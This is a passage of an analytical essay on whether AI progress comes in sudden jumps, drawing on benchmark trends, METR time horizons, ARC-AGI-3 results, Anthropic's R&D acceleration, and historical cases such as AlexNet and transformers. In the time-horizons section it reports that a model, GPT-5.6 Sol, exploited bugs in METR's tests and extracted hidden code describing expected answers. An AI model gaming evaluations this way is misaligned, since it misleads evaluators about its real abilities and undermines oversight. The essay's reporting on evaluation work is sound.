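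The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which warns that the early figures are very uncertain. The rise sped up around the time developers began to rely on reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through a problem in writing and reaching the right answer.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 about 13 months later, in September 2026. At the trend of 15 points a year, that gain would have taken 13.6 months, so Astra was less than a month ahead. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the period since September 2024, it was less than two months ahead. At the old rate of 8 points a year, it would be about a year ahead, but that lead built up over many models. The index therefore shows that growth sped up in 2024, with no large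 jump since.

AI Impacts' standard for a substantial jump, ten years of progress at once, is too demanding for a field that moves this fast. At the present rate, ten years of progress is 150 points, while the frontier rose by only about 30 between September 2024 and September 2026. A jump equal to one year of progress would already be alarming, but it would require a single model to gain 15 points at once, and Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear.

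Whether progress looks like a straight line depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can tell from a score how big a leap was. Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that every five points on the index doubles the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. By that rule, a steady rise of fifteen points a year means that task length grows eightfold each year. A scale can easily turn a curve into a line, but it is less likely to hide a large jump, because it would have to be compressed exactly where the jump occurred.

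A measure without a pass mark would avoid some of these problems. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI published data in late 2026 on how well its base models, the versions before any further training, had predicted text over time. Prediction error can fall smoothly long before a model passes any test, but it doesn't measure a lot of what users want. thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, to be more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

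### A leap on unfamiliar games

The sharpest recent rise in scores came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the aim themselves. A player's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tests every model with the same harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

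| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score on the standard harness | Implied ability minus task difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change". On the logistic scale, though, the best score rose by about 4.5 units in the four months to July and 1.4 units in the next six weeks, roughly one unit a month in both periods. Astra's score was close to what a steady trend through the two earlier models would have predicted.

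That calculation is rough because it uses only three points and treats a measure of efficiency as a probability of success. The pace was also extremely fast. At one unit a month, a score rises from 5 to 95 percent in six months, which leaves people very little time to react. But the benchmark only came out in March, so there was no long trend that a model could have jumped ahead of.

Scores on other tests of the same systems rose much more slowly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. That is about 0.15 logistic units a month, and at that pace the score would take more than three years to rise from 5 to 95 percent. A unit on one test isn't the same amount of ability as a unit on another, but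 the difference in pace is large.

Absolute scores differ just as much. On GDPx, a test of long professional tasks published in November, Astra scored 9.6 percent and the best model 12 percent, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Safety filters held both models back in some fields. If the tasks are similarly difficult, these scores are near the bottom of the steep part of the curve, so GDPx scores could be the next to appear to jump, even if the pace of progress stays the same.

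### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses a model's performance as a task length, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length at which it completes half the tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that task length strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, so it is a reasonable stand-in for task difficulty.

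The results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Although the models had not changed, the estimated horizon fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5.

By 2026 there were also few tasks left that the best models failed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months apart. Their estimated horizons were about five hours and twelve hours. At the trend rate of one doubling every 131 days, that gain would have taken about 165 days, so Opus 4.6 was roughly three months ahead of trend. But the 95 percent confidence interval for its horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could have been anywhere from two months behind the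 trend to more than a year ahead. A jump of a year's progress could have happened without METR being able to detect it.

Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these attempts to cheat.

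METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on work that requires judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

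Naam argues that even the earlier horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Using internal company data, he estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long. The two companies' tasks may not be comparable, and the OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks. Still, the gap between the workplace and benchmark estimates is a good reason not to assume that a jump on a benchmark means an equal jump in useful work.

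### A jump or a faster pace at Anthropic

The newest dispute is whether Anthropic's models jumped in 2026 or started improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal version of the Epoch index, which includes scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

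In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says he thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that progress made a single jump at Claude Mythos, a much stronger model than its predecessors, and otherwise kept the same pace. He accepts that someone who saw only the public models could argue for this view. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

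A jump can easily look like a faster pace over a short period. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, then jumps by 5 points and starts rising by 24 points a year. In the year that begins with the jump, it gains 29 points, so the pace seems to have nearly doubled, although the lasting increase is only 60 percent. A forecaster who missed the jump would expect another 29 points the next year instead of 24.

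METR also cautions that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers work that is easy to check, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with the leading companies, which would explain why the industry's frontier on the Epoch index shows no similar change. The evidence supports some increase in Anthropic's pace, but a moderate jump combined with a smaller increase in pace fits it about as well as a doubling.

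### Chess and image recognition

Earlier famous advances in AI were at most modest jumps relative to the usual pace of progress. AI Impacts looked at the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 and found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest, in 2008, was equal to about four years, and better hardware probably caused part of it because the testers had moved to faster computers around then.

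Chess ratings use a logistic curve too. A player expected to score 5 percent against a given champion must gain about 1,020 rating points before being expected to score 95 percent. Programs gained very roughly 50 points a year, so they would have needed about twenty years to go from nearly always losing to nearly always winning. The change looked more sudden to the public because IBM's Deep Blue lost its match against world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997.

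The 2012 result in image recognition is a better candidate for an easy step. In an annual contest called ImageNet, programs had to name the objects in photographs. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012, a neural network now known as AlexNet reduced it to 16.4 percent. At the earlier pace of 2.4 points a year, that improvement would have taken 3.9 years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of a linear trend. It was about four years ahead of an exponential one. Both estimates rest on only two earlier results, which are too few to firmly establish a jump.

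Three people at the University of Toronto built AlexNet and trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. The result persuaded most of the field to switch to neural networks. But the team depended on other people's work, including millions of photographs that tens of thousands of online workers had labelled, and graphics cards that the games industry had paid to develop. As with the ceramic superconductors, the last step took little work because the parts that required the most work were already available.

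### Transformers

In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. It beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German and took less computing power to train than several of them.

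Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that switching to the transformer helped as much as having about seven times the computing power, with a range from about 3 to 46 times. Better methods had been halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. A sevenfold gain is 2.8 halvings, so the transformer was equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress in methods.

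A fixed multiple may be the wrong way to express the transformer's value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and an older kind of network at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing power. A small advantage in 2017 would have become very large by the 2020s, when companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. So the transformer was cheap to develop and brought a large benefit, but most of that benefit arrived gradually as people paid for bigger computers.

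### Reasoning training

Reasoning training is the clearest recent case of a modest investment that brought quick gains. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and the full o1 followed in December. In Epoch AI's figures, o1-mini scored 136.6 and o1 scored 142.7, a gain of about six points in three months. The lasting effect was faster progress, with the frontier since rising by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. The gain from o1-mini to o1 was about two months ahead of the faster trend, or half a year ahead of the slower one.

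OpenAI has not published what o1 cost, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published figures for its own reasoning model, R1, released in January 2025. The training runs that turned its base model into R1 cost about $294,000, about a twentieth of the roughly $5.6 million spent on the base model's final training run. In an experimental version, reasoning training alone raised the score on a hard mathematics contest from about 16 percent to over 70 percent.

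These costs leave out salaries, failed experiments and the search for the method. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that something like this would work, so its costs reflect how hard the step was to copy more than how hard it was to find. R1 also needed a strong base model. Still, a 2023 survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues suggests that large improvements at low additional cost are common. Most of the techniques they examined for improving a finished model helped more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and techniques that involved further training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training run.

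The recent faster progress may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, reports that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow once reasoning training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. While that share is small, developers can increase this training tenfold without raising their total spending much, but after that another tenfold increase needs a far larger budget.

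### Two scores on one day

On the day Astra's score of 62.7 percent appeared, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9 percent for the same model on a second harness. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The second harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 98.6 percent on the second, while the cost of the test fell from about $26,000 to $17,000.

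The last step was apparently small. OpenAI had tried the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with a sixth of the output. The post doesn't give the hours worked, but both settings were already in use in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Switching them on for a test must have taken very little work compared with building either model.

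But the change unlocked very little new capability. People who used Astra in OpenAI's products already had both features, so the change mostly made the test measure what the model could do in those products. The most widely shared comparison, between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, was even less informative because, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent.

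Harnesses can still bring real gains when they first reach users. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another forum post, argues that much of the change in what AI could do for programmers between April and December 2025 came from Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code rather than from better models. This is plausible, because a model that can run programs and keep track of its work can finish tasks it could not finish in a chat window. But nobody outside the companies knows how much work those tools took to build.

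### Effort that outsiders cannot see

Information about effort is also missing for the larger advances. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "years of research and big bets", which suggests a lot of effort but gives no amount. As with computer chips, a smooth rise in the Epoch index does not show that each step took the same work. Developers are clearly spending more, but they don't publish enough for anyone to calculate the return on effort.

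According to figures OpenAI has begun to release, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62 percent in a month. OpenAI does not pay list prices itself, and the figure covers only one input to research, leaving out most of the computing power used in its experiments.

METR saw far more at Anthropic. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration, and its very uncertain estimate is that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR quotes an Anthropic researcher who preferred another explanation, but the report describes it only as a factor other than AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

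Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is a reasonable ground for secrecy. It is also weak evidence that at least some of the speedup came from ideas or methods that would be easier to copy than they were to find, because competitors would not need a report to think of spending more.

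Outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos or Astra came from a new idea that took little effort or from far more work on old ideas unless they have data on the effort involved. Without that data, they also cannot check Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity.
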